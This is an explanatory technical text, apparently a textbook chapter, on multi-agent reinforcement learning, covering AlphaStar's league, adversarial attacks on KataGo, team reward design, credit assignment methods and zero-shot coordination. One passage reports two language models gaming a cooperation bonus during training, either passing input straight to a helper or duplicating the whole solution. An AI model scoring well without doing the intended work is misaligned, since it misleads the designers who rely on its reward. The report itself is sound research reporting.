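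DeepMind used a related approach in AlphaStar, a program for the video game StarCraft II. Players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time, and can see only part of what the opponent is doing. An agent has around 10²⁶ possible actions at each step. Army types counter each other much as in rock-paper-scissors. DeepMind found that even fictitious play did not produce strong agents.

*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, describes the solution, a league of three types of agent with different jobs. All of the agents started from networks that had learned to imitate human players from 971,000 recorded games, and then trained in the league.

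- Main agents try to beat everyone. They spent 35% of their games on ordinary self-play and most of the rest on past members of the league, with more games against the members they found hardest.
- Main exploiters play against the main agents and look for their weaknesses. Once an exploiter beats all the main agents in more than 70% of games, or runs out of time, the league stores a frozen copy, and the exploiter starts again from the imitation network.
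- League exploiters look for strategies that no member of the league can beat.

The main agents chose past opponents with a probability proportional to (1 − w)ᵖ, where w is the agent's win rate against that opponent and a larger p favours difficult opponents more strongly. If p = 2 and an agent beats three opponents in 90%, 50% and 20% of games, it plays 1%, 28% and 71% of its games against them, respectively. With equal weights, an exploiter with a rare but devastating strategy would have had little effect on training, because the league eventually contained almost 900 players and each would have accounted for about one game in 900.

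An exploiter can specialise in a trick that works only against the current main agent, without being a good all-round player. The main agent then learns to handle the trick because it keeps playing against a frozen copy of the exploiter. In smaller test runs, plain self-play produced highly rated agents that were more prone to forget how to beat their past versions.

After its league had trained for 44 days, AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the top tier on the official game server, in 2019. It did so with all three playable races and ranked above 99.8% of active players. Human data also contributed to this result. The network trained to imitate human players already ranked above 84% of players, and Vinyals and colleagues found the human data critical during later training too. AlphaStar played under anonymous accounts, so opponents could not study it over many games. Vinyals and colleagues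 acknowledge that these matches don't directly measure how exploitable it was. Grzegorz Komincz, a professional player, said at the time that he could still spot some of its weaknesses.

### Beating a superhuman Go program

Wang and colleagues looked for such weaknesses in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, which learns with an improved form of AlphaZero's loop. They froze a KataGo network, the victim, and trained a second program, the adversary, to beat it using only legal moves. The adversary also learned with an AlphaZero-style loop, with two changes. It trained only on its own moves, so that it would not learn to imitate the victim, and its search used the victim's network instead of its own to predict the victim's replies.

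The adversary started with random weights and would have lost every game against the finished KataGo, so it first trained against older, weaker versions and moved to a stronger one whenever its win rate passed a threshold. Later, the researchers also let KataGo search more.

The first adversary was trained with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It won by getting KataGo to end the game too early under the computer scoring rules. After the researchers added a rule that prevented this, the adversary lost all 1,000 games of a new test.

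A new adversary, trained against the protected version, found a deeper problem. KataGo rates large groups of stones that form a closed ring as safe even when they are about to be captured. Its estimated chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game and dropped only a move or so before it lost the group. Training this adversary took 14% as much computing power as training KataGo. The adversary won 97.3% of its games when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than any human. At ten million simulations per move, which take over an hour even on an expensive home computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games.

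The adversary beats KataGo but otherwise plays Go so badly that amateurs beat it. Since KataGo beats professionals and professionals beat amateurs, the results form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. This cycle includes a superhuman program, which is evidence against the idea that cycles become unimportant as players improve. A rating can miss this kind of weakness because it summarises a program's results against the opponents it happens to meet, while exploitability depends on the opponent that would do best against it. If the players take each colour equally often, the value of the game is zero by symmetry, so the adversary's 97.3% win rate means that KataGo's exploitability at that setting is at least about 0.95 out of a maximum of 1. It could be higher, because a better adversary may exist.

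Other superhuman Go programs share KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Those rates are low, but amateurs can beat the adversary, so it should have won no games. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the strategy from game records and won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, with no computer assistance. Timbers and colleagues trained a similar adversary against a replica of AlphaZero. It won 90% of games when the replica played without search and 65% when the replica ran 800 simulations per move.

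### Attempts to repair KataGo

From December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, started 0.08% of its training games from hand-made positions that contained the ring-shaped groups. The original adversary soon stopped winning. But after Wang and colleagues trained it further against the repaired networks, it won 47% of games against a May 2023 version of KataGo.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. The first of these was an arms race of nine rounds. In each round they trained KataGo with the latest adversary as its opponent in 18% of games, then trained the adversary to beat the improved KataGo. The second replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board in small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. Wu had suggested that the convolutional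 design might cause the problem. The table lists results for attacks on ring-shaped groups. The 27% figure comes from the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*.

| Victim | Simulations per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo May 2023, hand-made positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo December 2023, hand-made positions | 4,096 | 65% |
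| KataGo December 2023, hand-made positions | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo May 2024, hand-made positions | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The rates show that none of the defences held, but they don't rank the defences, because each adversary had a different amount of training. The December 2023 version also had an entirely different weakness, in which KataGo gave away two stones for no reason and ran into the rule against repeating a position. The adversary that exploited it won 91% of games at 512 simulations per move.

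The arms race worked well against known attacks. At 256 simulations, each new KataGo quickly learned to beat the adversary it trained against in more than 95% of games, and the final version also beat all the earlier adversaries. Tseng and colleagues then trained a new adversary outside the nine rounds. With less than 5% of the defender's computing power, it won 81% of games at 512 simulations, again by attacking a ring-shaped group, but only 4% at 4,096. The defence had made attacks harder without removing the underlying mistake. The variations on the attack look much the same to a human and are equally easy to counter, but KataGo apparently learned to recognise particular examples instead of the general idea.

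The vision transformer reached roughly top human level and was just as vulnerable, so the convolutional design can't be the whole explanation. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play. Both copies misjudge ring-shaped groups in the same way, so neither has a reason to attack one, and the error never loses a game. This would explain how the error survived millions of games, but not fully why KataGo still made it after training on positions where it led to a loss. Wu puts more weight on how neural networks learn. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, he says that the usual rules of thumb for whether a group is safe fail for rings. He says KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, but there are too many combinations to cover with examples, and the research problem remains unsolved. The two explanations are compatible, since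 self-play would determine which examples the network sees, and the way it learns would determine how far it generalises from them.

Both research teams suggest PSRO and other population methods as possible remedies, because these methods search for unfamiliar strategies during training. The computing power required is a major obstacle. In the nine-round arms race, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to defend against them.

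## Joint rewards and the division of credit in a team

The rules of Go determine each player's reward, but when agents work as a team, the designer has to decide how much each agent's reward should depend on what its teammates achieve. The agents then have to learn from results that several of them produced together, which is often harder than choosing the rewards.

### From individual to joint rewards

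Take two agents, and let X be the reward that agent 1 earns for itself and Y the reward that agent 2 earns. The designer can train agent 1 on

R₁ = X + λY

and agent 2 on R₂ = Y + λX. With λ = 0, each agent learns from its own reward alone. With λ = 1, both learn from the sum, which is a joint reward. Values in between give each agent a weighted share in the other's success. Researchers have trained agents on the plain sum in social dilemmas, and have varied λ in negotiations between language models.

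In the prisoner's dilemma, players may need to put a large weight λ on each other's rewards before cooperating is the better choice. Against a cooperator, cooperating yields 3 + 3λ and defecting yields 5, so cooperating is better if λ is above 2/3. Against a defector, cooperating yields 5λ and defecting yields 1 + λ, so cooperating is better if λ is above 1/4.

| λ | Best reply to a cooperator | Best reply to a defector | Equilibria in fixed choices |
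|---|---|---|---|
| **Below 1/4** | Defect | Defect | Both defect |
| **1/4 to 2/3** | Defect | Cooperate | One cooperates, the other defects |
| **Above 2/3** | Cooperate | Cooperate | Both cooperate |

With λ = 0.5, if one agent defects and the other cooperates, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 2.5, so each agent does better as the defector. A moderate share in the partner's reward therefore removes the original dilemma but creates a new conflict over which agent cooperates.

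Sometimes the designer starts with a team score and has to set each agent's reward. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give an example in which two agents score 10 if both choose action 1, 7 if only one does and 0 if neither does. Suppose the designer splits the 10 equally. If the agent that chose action 1 gets 3 of the 7 and the other gets 4, both agents do best by choosing action 1. If they get 1 and 6 instead, an agent whose partner chooses action 1 can raise its reward from 5 to 6 by switching to action 2, which lowers the team score to 7. Giving both agents the whole team score avoids this, because neither agent's reward can then rise unless the other's does too.

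### OpenAI Five and "team spirit"

OpenAI moved from mostly individual rewards to a joint reward within a single training run of OpenAI Five, its program for playing Dota 2. In this video game, two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. Each player controls one character, called a hero, and makes around 20,000 decisions in a game of about 45 minutes.

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) explains that rewarding only the final win would have made learning much slower, so OpenAI added smaller rewards for things human players generally consider good. Winning gave every hero on the team a reward of 5, while each hero got 0.006 for itself per unit of gold it collected and lost 1 when it died. OpenAI also subtracted the enemy heroes' average reward from each hero's reward, which made the game between the two teams zero-sum.

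A weight called team spirit, written τ, determined how much the five heroes shared. If hero i earned ρᵢ and the team's average was ρ̄, the hero's final reward was

rᵢ = (1 − τ) · ρᵢ + τ · ρ̄

Suppose one hero earns a reward of 1 and its four teammates earn nothing.

| τ | Hero that earned the reward | Each teammate |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| **0.3** | 0.76 | 0.06 |
| **0.8** | 0.36 | 0.16 |
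| **1** | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The ratio of the two columns corresponds to λ, so a team spirit of 0.3 gives a λ of only 0.08, and a team spirit of 0.8 gives a λ of 0.44.

OpenAI raised τ from 0.3 to 1 during training. Early on, a hero that has not yet learned to fight needs clear feedback on its own actions, but with a high τ, much of its reward depends on what its four untrained teammates do. Later, a low τ does harm because a hero may collect gold that a teammate could use better. At τ = 1, each hero's reward depends only on how well the whole team does.

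Short experiments supported the low starting value of τ. Berner and colleagues measured skill on a scale where random play scores 0, a simple hand-written program about 105 and the final OpenAI Five 254. Agents learned fastest with τ = 0 up to a score of about 125, and with τ = 0.5 at scores of 150 to 175. The experiments stopped long before expert level, and Berner and colleagues only hypothesize that τ = 1 is better late in training. A second large training run matched OpenAI Five's skill with τ at 0.8, before the planned increase to 1.

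In self-play, copies of one network controlled all five heroes on a team, and they played 80% of their games against the latest version and 20% against older ones. In August 2018, OpenAI Five lost two games against professionals at the annual world championship. In April 2019, it beat the reigning champions, OG, 2–0, the first time an AI system had beaten the world champions of an esport. OpenAI then let the public play against it for four days, and it won 99.4% of 7,257 games, though this counts 3,140 games that the human teams abandoned. Twenty-nine teams beat it. The game was a restricted version of Dota 2, with 17 of the 117 heroes, and hand-written rules decided which items the heroes bought.

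### One score for three agents

In a hypothetical warehouse, three agents share one score, the number of parcels they pack in an hour. The worker packs parcels, the helper brings it boxes and the idler stands in a corner. The worker can pack 6 parcels alone and 10 with the helper. The helper can't pack anything itself.

Under a joint reward, all three agents receive 10. A difference reward instead compares the team score with what it would have been if one agent had done nothing:

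Dᵢ = G(a) − G(a, with agent i's action replaced by a default action)

G is the team score and a is the list of all the agents' actions.

| | Team score | Score if this agent had done nothing | Difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Worker** | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| **Helper** | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| **Idler** | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The difference rewards add up to 14 because four of the parcels required both the worker and the helper, and each agent gets full credit for those four. Each reward measures what the team would lose without that agent, not the agent's share of the score.

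Suppose the idler could sort returned goods, which would add 1 to the score whatever the others do. The worker and helper are still learning, and they score 10 in half of the rounds and 0 in the rest. If the idler does nothing in a good round, its reward of 10 is well above the average of 5, so the policy gradient makes idling more likely, while a bad round makes it less likely. These large updates cancel out over many rounds, but they make the small benefit of sorting hard to detect. The idler would have to try each action about 200 times before the difference between the two average rewards was twice its standard error. With a difference reward, the idler gets 1 for sorting and 0 for idling in every round.

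Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, found inactive agents when they trained teams on a joint reward, and called this the "lazy agent" problem. They attributed it to each agent's partial view of the situation, which means an agent may be rewarded for something a teammate did out of its sight.

An agent may also become lazy because its first attempts do damage. If an agent knocks over two parcels whenever it tries to sort, trying lowers the team's reward and gives the agent a negative difference reward, so it learns to stay idle before it has become good enough to help. A difference reward makes the feedback more precise, but it doesn't make an agent practise a skill that becomes useful only later.

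Free-riding has a different cause. A free rider benefits from the team's result without contributing, because contributing would lower its own reward by more than it gets back. Suppose the energy used in sorting lowers the idler's reward by 0.5, and the designer divides the score equally among the three agents instead of giving each the full score. Sorting then adds only 1/3 to the idler's reward, so idling is its best choice even though the team does worse. Better training would only make the idler find this choice more reliably. The designer has to change the reward, for example by giving each agent the full score or its difference reward.

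Any action that increases agent i's difference reward also increases the team score, because the second term doesn't depend on what agent i did. *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, 2017) describes two practical drawbacks of difference rewards. Computing the second term usually takes an extra simulation for each agent, and it isn't always obvious what the default action should be. For a car in traffic, "doing nothing" could mean stopping or keeping its speed.

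### COMA's counterfactual baseline

Foerster and colleagues replaced the extra simulations with a neural network called the critic. Their method, COMA (counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients), relies on centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, often in a simulator, the critic can use the full state of the game and every agent's action. Each agent's policy uses only what that agent can observe, so the agents can act without the critic after training.

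The critic estimates Q(s, a), the team's expected return after the agents take the actions a in state s. The advantage of agent i's action compares this estimate with the average over everything the agent might have done instead, while its teammates' actions stay the same:

Aᵢ(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Σ_b πᵢ(b) · Q(s, a with agent i's action replaced by b)

Here πᵢ(b) is the probability that agent i's policy assigns to action b. The agent's own policy replaces the default action.

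Suppose the idler idles with probability 0.9 and sorts with probability 0.1. In a good round, Q is 10 if it idles and 11 if it sorts, so the baseline is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 11 = 10.1. The advantage is −0.1 for idling and +0.9 for sorting. In a bad round, Q is 0 if it idles and 1 if it sorts, so the baseline is 0.1 and the advantages are the same, which means the luck of the other two agents doesn't affect them.

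COMA's critic takes the teammates' actions as an input and returns one value for each action available to a single agent. With five agents and ten actions each, it has ten outputs. A critic with a separate output for every combination of actions would need 100,000, which would be impractical.

Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on small battles in StarCraft, in which each agent controlled one unit and could see only that unit's surroundings. On average, COMA did better than other methods that combined policies with critics. Its best agents were competitive with programs that controlled all the units centrally and could see everything. But the advantages are accurate only if the critic accurately estimates the value of actions the agents did not take. COMA also did poorly in later tests.

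### Splitting the value: VDN and QMIX

Sunehag and colleagues took another route, value decomposition. In their value-decomposition networks (VDN), every agent has its own network, which estimates a value Qᵢ for each of its actions from the agent's observations. The sum of these values has to predict the team's return:

Q_tot = Q₁ + Q₂ + … + Qₙ

Training compares Q_tot, the sum of the agents' individual values, with the return the team received and adjusts all the networks to reduce the error. The networks learn each agent's share without being given it, because only some divisions of the score predict the results well. After training, each agent picks the action with its own highest value, and these choices together also maximise the sum.

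A sum can't represent the fact that the helper is useful only when the worker is packing. If all four combinations of the worker and helper being active or inactive appear equally often in training, even the best fit is slightly wrong for all four.

| | True score | Best fit with a sum |
|---|---|---|
| **Both active** | 10 | 9 |
| **Only the worker** | 6 | 7 |
| **Only the helper** | 0 | 1 |
| **Neither** | 0 | −1 |

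The fit still ranks having both active first, so the agents would choose correctly.

*QMIX* (2018) introduced a method that replaces the sum with a small neural network, which combines the agents' values and can take the full state into account during training. The only restriction is that Q_tot must never fall when an agent's value rises:

∂Q_tot / ∂Qᵢ ≥ 0 for every agent i

QMIX enforces this by allowing no negative weights in the mixing network, so each agent can still pick its own best action without consulting the others. Let Q_w and Q_h be 1 when the worker and helper are active and 0 when they are not. The formula Q_tot = 6 · Q_w + 4 · max(0, Q_w + Q_h − 1) obeys this restriction and gives all four scores exactly.

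QMIX can't represent a situation where an agent's best action depends on what its teammates do at the same moment. The two-door game is the simplest case. Left is better than right if the partner goes left and worse if the partner goes right, but QMIX has to rank one door above the other for each agent. If the training data contain all four combinations equally often, two kinds of fit are equally good. One assigns 1 to the pair left–left and 1/3 to the other three pairs, so both agents go left and collect the full reward. The other assigns 2/3 to three pairs, including a mismatched one, and sends the agents to different doors. Further training should correct the second fit, because the agents would keep choosing the mismatched pair and earning nothing.

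A wrong value function can lead to a bad policy, though *MAVEN* (2019) points out that it does not always do so. *Weighted QMIX* (2020) gives a payoff table in which the best pair of actions is worth 8, but QMIX values it at −12 and picks a different pair. More computing power or exploration would not help, because these values are the best fit QMIX's restriction allows, even when training covers every pair of actions.

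### MAPPO and a comparison of the methods

MAPPO (multi-agent proximal policy optimisation) also uses a critic during training, but this critic estimates only the value V(s) of the state. In its simplest form, the advantage at step t is

Aₜ = Rₜ − V(sₜ)

where Rₜ is the team's return from that step onwards. Like GRPO, MAPPO limits how far one update can change a policy, which lets it use the same games for several updates.

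Because the formula contains nothing specific to one agent, the idle agent's actions get the same advantage as the working agent's after a good round. The critic removes the noise from easy or difficult situations, but not the noise from teammates' choices. MAPPO relies on many games to average out the effects of those choices.

*Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues, 2020) compared nine methods on 25 tasks with teams of two to ten agents. The table gives the average best return on four of the tasks. Independent PPO is the counterpart of MAPPO in which each agent has its own critic and treats its teammates as part of the environment.

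| | Independent PPO | COMA | MAPPO | VDN | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Catching a moving target** | 19.4 | 8.7 | 18.5 | 24.5 | 31.2 |
| **StarCraft battle (MMM2)** | 11.4 | 7.0 | 17.8 | 18.5 | 18.4 |
| **Gathering food, 4 agents** | 0.67 | 0.12 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| **Tiny warehouse, 4 robots** | 31.8 | 1.2 | 49.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

COMA, which assigns credit most explicitly, did badly on most tasks. Papoudakis and colleagues found that its counterfactual advantages varied too much to be useful. VDN and QMIX did well where rewards were frequent. In the warehouse, where robots earn a reward only for completing a delivery, both methods learned almost nothing, probably because there was rarely any reward to divide.

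MAPPO did well almost everywhere. It led VDN and QMIX partly because it could train on ten times as many steps. Papoudakis and colleagues chose this ratio because VDN and QMIX can reuse old games and MAPPO can't. But COMA had the same number of steps as MAPPO, so the amount of data can't explain the gap between those two. In teams of this size, then, dividing credit precisely mattered less than learning stably from many games.

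### The climbing game

Some cooperative games are difficult even if every agent knows exactly what its actions contributed. In the climbing game, a standard example, two players each choose A, B or C, and both receive the number in the cell where their choices meet. The averages are what each choice earns against a partner who chooses at random.

| | A | B | C | Row player's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
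| **A** | 11 | −30 | 0 | −6.3 |
| **B** | −30 | 7 | 0 | −7.7 |
| **C** | 0 | 6 | 5 | 3.7 |
| **Column player's average** | −6.3 | −5.7 | 1.7 | |

The pair earns the highest reward, 11, when both players choose A. But at the start of training the partner explores at random, so choosing A yields an average reward of −6.3. C has the best average for both players, so both learn to choose C and the pair earns 5. *Analysing Factorizations of Action-Value Networks for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls this effect relative overgeneralization. Agents underestimate an action that is excellent when the partner chooses the matching action, because during training the partner mostly chooses others.

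How long the pair keeps earning 5 depends on how much the players explore. Suppose each player chooses at random with probability ε and otherwise plays the action it rates highest. Once ε falls below 12%, the column player does better with B, which earns 6 against C. Below about 8%, the row player also switches to B, and the pair earns 7.

The climb ends there because two B's are an equilibrium, so neither player has a reason to switch to A first. A player who tries A against B loses 30. If the column player chooses only A or B, A is the row player's best choice only when the column player chooses A more than 77% of the time.

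Papoudakis and colleagues had their agents play the game 25 times in a row, so the best possible return was 275. MAPPO and independent PPO both scored 175 in every run, which is 7 per round. VDN and QMIX also averaged 175, though their results varied widely between runs, and COMA averaged 185.

A central critic doesn't solve the problem because the agents are right to assign A a low value, given how their partner currently behaves. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that, in this game, separate critics and a central one produce the same average policy update. If VDN trains on all nine combinations equally often, its best fit values two A's at −9.2 instead of 11 and two C's at 8.8 instead of 5.

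*Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (2023) reports a version of MAPPO that does reach 275. Its optimistic updates give less weight to results that are worse than expected, since the partner's exploration may have caused them. The 11 that A can earn then influences the agents' policies more than the −30 does. The approach suits the climbing game because the game's payoffs are fixed. In a game with random payoffs, an optimistic agent could overvalue an action after a lucky result.

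OpenAI Five had a similar problem on a larger scale. At one stage, all five heroes stayed together on one of the three main paths across the map and fought whoever came along. This brought more reward in the short term but gave up the resources on the other two paths. OpenAI responded by assigning heroes to paths at random and penalising them for leaving, although a later experiment suggested this had made little difference.

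### When the team score measures the wrong thing

A joint reward makes agents pursue the team score, which may not match what the designer wanted. Liu and colleagues describe how this can happen when two small language models, trained with a multi-agent version of GRPO, write Python programs together. One model writes a helper function, and the other writes the main function without seeing the helper's code. The joint reward depends on whether both functions exist, whether the code is valid and how many tests the program passes. To encourage cooperation, the researchers added a bonus if the main function calls the helper.

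It is easy to check whether the main function calls the helper function, but a call doesn't show that the two have divided the work. Some of the programming problems, such as finding the length of a string, were too simple to split. On these, training gradually led to what Liu and colleagues call invalid cooperation, in which the main function only passes its input to the helper and returns the answer. They gave extra reward for main functions that contained logic of their own, and built a new set of problems that two programmers could sensibly share.

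Giving the main function its own logic doesn't guarantee cooperation either. After training, the main function often called the helper function but also contained a complete second solution, in case the first one crashed. In one example, the task was to return the larger of two values, each of which could be a number or text. The helper function converted only the first value to a number, so it failed if the second was text, and the main function then solved the problem alone. Liu and colleagues consider such backups useful for small models that make many mistakes. But the program meets the conditions for the cooperation bonus even though one model has solved the whole task and the other has duplicated part of that work.

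The researchers acknowledge that such a simple reward is vulnerable to reward hacking, or scoring well without doing what the designer wanted. A difference reward could detect the duplicated work. If the program still passes the same tests after someone replaces the helper function with one that always fails, the helper contributed nothing. The same check would miss a main function that only passes its input to the helper, because that program stops working without the helper.

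## Cooperating with partners the agent did not train with

Agents that earn a perfect joint reward with their training partner may earn nothing with a stranger, as in the two-door game. Zero-shot coordination is the task of working with a partner the agent has never practiced with. Self-play prepares agents poorly for it, even in a game with a single move.

### The lever game

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes a game in which two players who can't communicate each pull one of ten levers. If they pull the same lever, they receive its reward, and otherwise they get nothing. The reward is 1.0 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth.

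Two agents that train together by self-play settle on one of the nine levers that give a reward of 1.0, and chance events early in training determine which one. Agents from separate runs therefore choose the same lever about one time in nine, for an average reward of 0.11. If both pulled the lever that gives 0.9, they would get 0.9 every time, about eight times as much. Agents that have not trained together can coordinate on that lever because it is the only one with a different reward.

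Other-Play, the training method that Hu and colleagues propose, makes this difference count during training. An agent still plays with a copy of itself, but at the start of each game the method randomly relabels things that are interchangeable under the rules, separately for each player. If the agent always pulls the lever it sees as number 3, its copy ends up pulling a random one of the nine. The 0.9 lever always stays where it is, because swapping it with another would change the rewards. An agent that pulls the 0.9 lever with probability p, and otherwise one of the nine, earns on average

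0.9 · p² + (1 − p)² / 9

This is 0.9 if p = 1 and 0.11 if p = 0. In training runs with 30 random seeds, Other-Play agents coordinated on the 0.9 lever, with their training partner and with agents they had not trained with.

Hu and colleagues prove that if one designer uses Other-Play, the other can do no better than to use it too, assuming the players share no labels for the levers. People often do share labels or similar clues. Two friends who lose each other in New York may both think of the same landmark, even though the payoffs don't single it out. Other-Play is designed to ignore such clues.

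### Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. The cards come in five colours with ranks from 1 to 5, and the team tries to build a stack of each colour in order, for a maximum of 25 points. On each turn a player plays a card, discards one or gives a hint, which points out all the cards of one colour or one rank in a teammate's hand. Each hint uses a token, and the team starts with eight. The game ends after three wrongly played cards, and the team then scores zero under the official rules.

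There aren't enough hints to describe every card, so good players read more into a hint than its literal content. If a teammate points out your only red card, you might guess that it is playable, since there would be little reason to mention it otherwise. A stranger could make the same guess, but wouldn't guess some of the codes that self-play can produce. In an example from *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023), a hint about blue cards means the partner should play the leftmost card.

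In *The Hanabi Challenge*, Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) trained agents by self-play and then paired agents from independent runs. Their best two-player agent of one type averaged 22.73 points with itself. Ten agents of this type each scored at least 20 when paired with themselves, but scores dropped sharply in mixed pairs, in some cases to almost zero. One agent used colour hints to mean that its partner could discard its fourth card, while another used different colours to indicate which card to play. Bard and colleagues did not test the agents with people.

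A second type of agent, Rainbow, learned nearly the same conventions in every run. Bard and colleagues suspect this is partly because it remembered only the last action, which left fewer codes to choose from. Rainbow agents from separate runs would presumably play well together, but the best of them played badly with agents of the first type.

Hu and colleagues applied Other-Play to Hanabi by shuffling the five colours, which are interchangeable under the rules. For each method they trained twelve agents, using four network designs and three random seeds per design, and had every pair play 10,000 games.

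| Training method | Score with training partner | Score with agents from other runs |
|---|---|---|
| **Self-play** | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| **Other-Play** | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| **Self-play with card prediction** | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| **Other-Play with card prediction** | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play scores in the first column are almost the same, so a designer who looked only at them could not tell these methods apart. Card prediction is an extra task in which the agent predicts whether its cards are playable. It improved cross-play even more than Other-Play did, probably because it encouraged the agents to act on what hints literally reveal.

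Shuffling the colours rules out codes in which red and blue mean different moves, but agents can still learn a code that treats all colours alike. For example, one Other-Play agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card".

Hu and colleagues also recruited 20 people from a board game club, who knew Hanabi but weren't experts. Each played one game with an Other-Play bot and one with a self-play bot from earlier work. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play bot and lost all their lives in 45% of games, compared with 9.15 points and 85% of games with the self-play bot. Teams that lost all their lives kept their points in this test. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of relabelling, because the bots also came from different training set-ups. But the self-play bot had averaged 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in the random seed, more than twice its score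 with the club's members, which shows that cross-play can be a poor guide to play with people.

### Other ways to prevent private codes

Other-Play needs a list of a game's symmetries. The list is easy to write for the colours in Hanabi, but finding the symmetries of an arbitrary game is computationally hard, as Cui, Hu and colleagues point out in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022). They use a chain of agents instead. The first learns to play with a partner that moves at random, the second learns to play with the first, and so on. Random moves carry no hidden meaning, so the first agent has no code to learn from its partner. Hu's team had tried this approach without success, but Cui and colleagues got competitive results by training all the agents in the chain at the same time.

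Off-belief learning takes a similar approach. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) explains that agents at the first level interpret past actions only by their literal content, while agents at later levels may infer more. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best methods of this kind now score above 24 in cross-play in two-player Hanabi. Agents whose designers agree on a method can therefore cooperate in that game almost as well with strangers as with their training partners.

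Scores with people are much lower. In a 2021 contest at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, 21 people each played two games with each of seven agents. The agent Cyclone averaged 16.5 points, 4 more than an off-belief agent that had been the best with human partners until then. An agent can avoid every arbitrary code without having learned the ones that people use. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) describes Cyclone, which differed mainly in being trained on models of human decisions.

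### Overcooked

Overcooked tests coordination through movement instead of hints. Two cooks share a small kitchen, where they put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, then plate and serve it. Both get the same reward for each soup. If both try to step onto the same square, neither moves (*On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination*, 2024). In a cramped kitchen, the cooks mainly have to avoid collisions, while in another layout they work in separate areas with different access to ingredients and have to divide the labour.

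For *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and Ho (2019) recorded people playing and trained a model to imitate them. Self-play agents did very well when paired with themselves, but when paired with the human model they did significantly worse than agents trained with it. Agents trained with the model also did better with real people, but by a smaller margin, so testing with a human model can exaggerate the benefit of training with one. An experiment with a planning program points to the same weakness, since planning around a simulated human partner helped only when the program had the exact model that controlled the partner.

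Strouse, McKee and colleagues introduced Fictitious Co-Play in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021). The method uses no recordings of people. It trains a set of agents by self-play from different random starting points and saves each one at three stages: untrained, halfway and finished. A new agent then trains with these frozen partners. Because the finished partners have different habits, the new agent can't rely on a single convention. The early versions are slow and clumsy, so the new agent learns to work around partners who make mistakes. People scored higher with this agent than with agents trained by self-play or with a model of human play, and they preferred playing with it.

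However, the partners in this training all try to maximise the game's reward. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen with onions and tomatoes where a person prefers to cook tomato soup. A Fictitious Co-Play agent ignored the person's moves towards the tomatoes and added onions to the pot, which produced worthless mixed soups. The paper concludes that some training partners should have preferences that are suboptimal under the game's reward.

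Random starting points don't guarantee that training partners will use different conventions. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) introduced CoMeDi, which, to make them differ, rewards each new partner for playing well with itself and badly with the previous ones. In a study with 25 people on one Overcooked layout, CoMeDi was the only one of four agents to beat 3.25, the average score people achieved with an expert human partner. The margin was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045). In nearly half of 5,000 sampled situations from play with people, the players' behaviour fitted one of the training conventions with a probability above 50%.

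### Drifting away from human language

Agents that can send messages have far more opportunities to develop private codes. If the reward depends only on whether the team succeeds, any word can mean anything as long as both agents use it the same way.

*Natural Language Does Not Emerge "Naturally" in Multi-Agent Dialog* (Kottur, Moura and colleagues, 2017) shows that agents trained together can solve a task with a code that is unlike human language. One agent saw an object that had one of four shapes, one of four colours and one of four styles, and another asked it questions to find out two of these properties. The agents could exchange only symbols that had no meaning at the start. When the vocabulary was large enough, the answering agent gave each of the 64 objects its own symbol and used it whatever the question was. The pair solved the task almost perfectly, but the code had no words for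 "red" or "square", so it was of little help with new combinations. The agents developed something more like a human language only after the researchers restricted their vocabulary and the answering agent's memory.

Agents that start with human language can still drift away from it. In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues trained a model on human negotiations in English, then improved it by having it negotiate with a copy of itself. When both copies learned from their rewards, their language diverged from English. The researchers therefore froze one copy and continued to train the other on human dialogues as well as on rewards.

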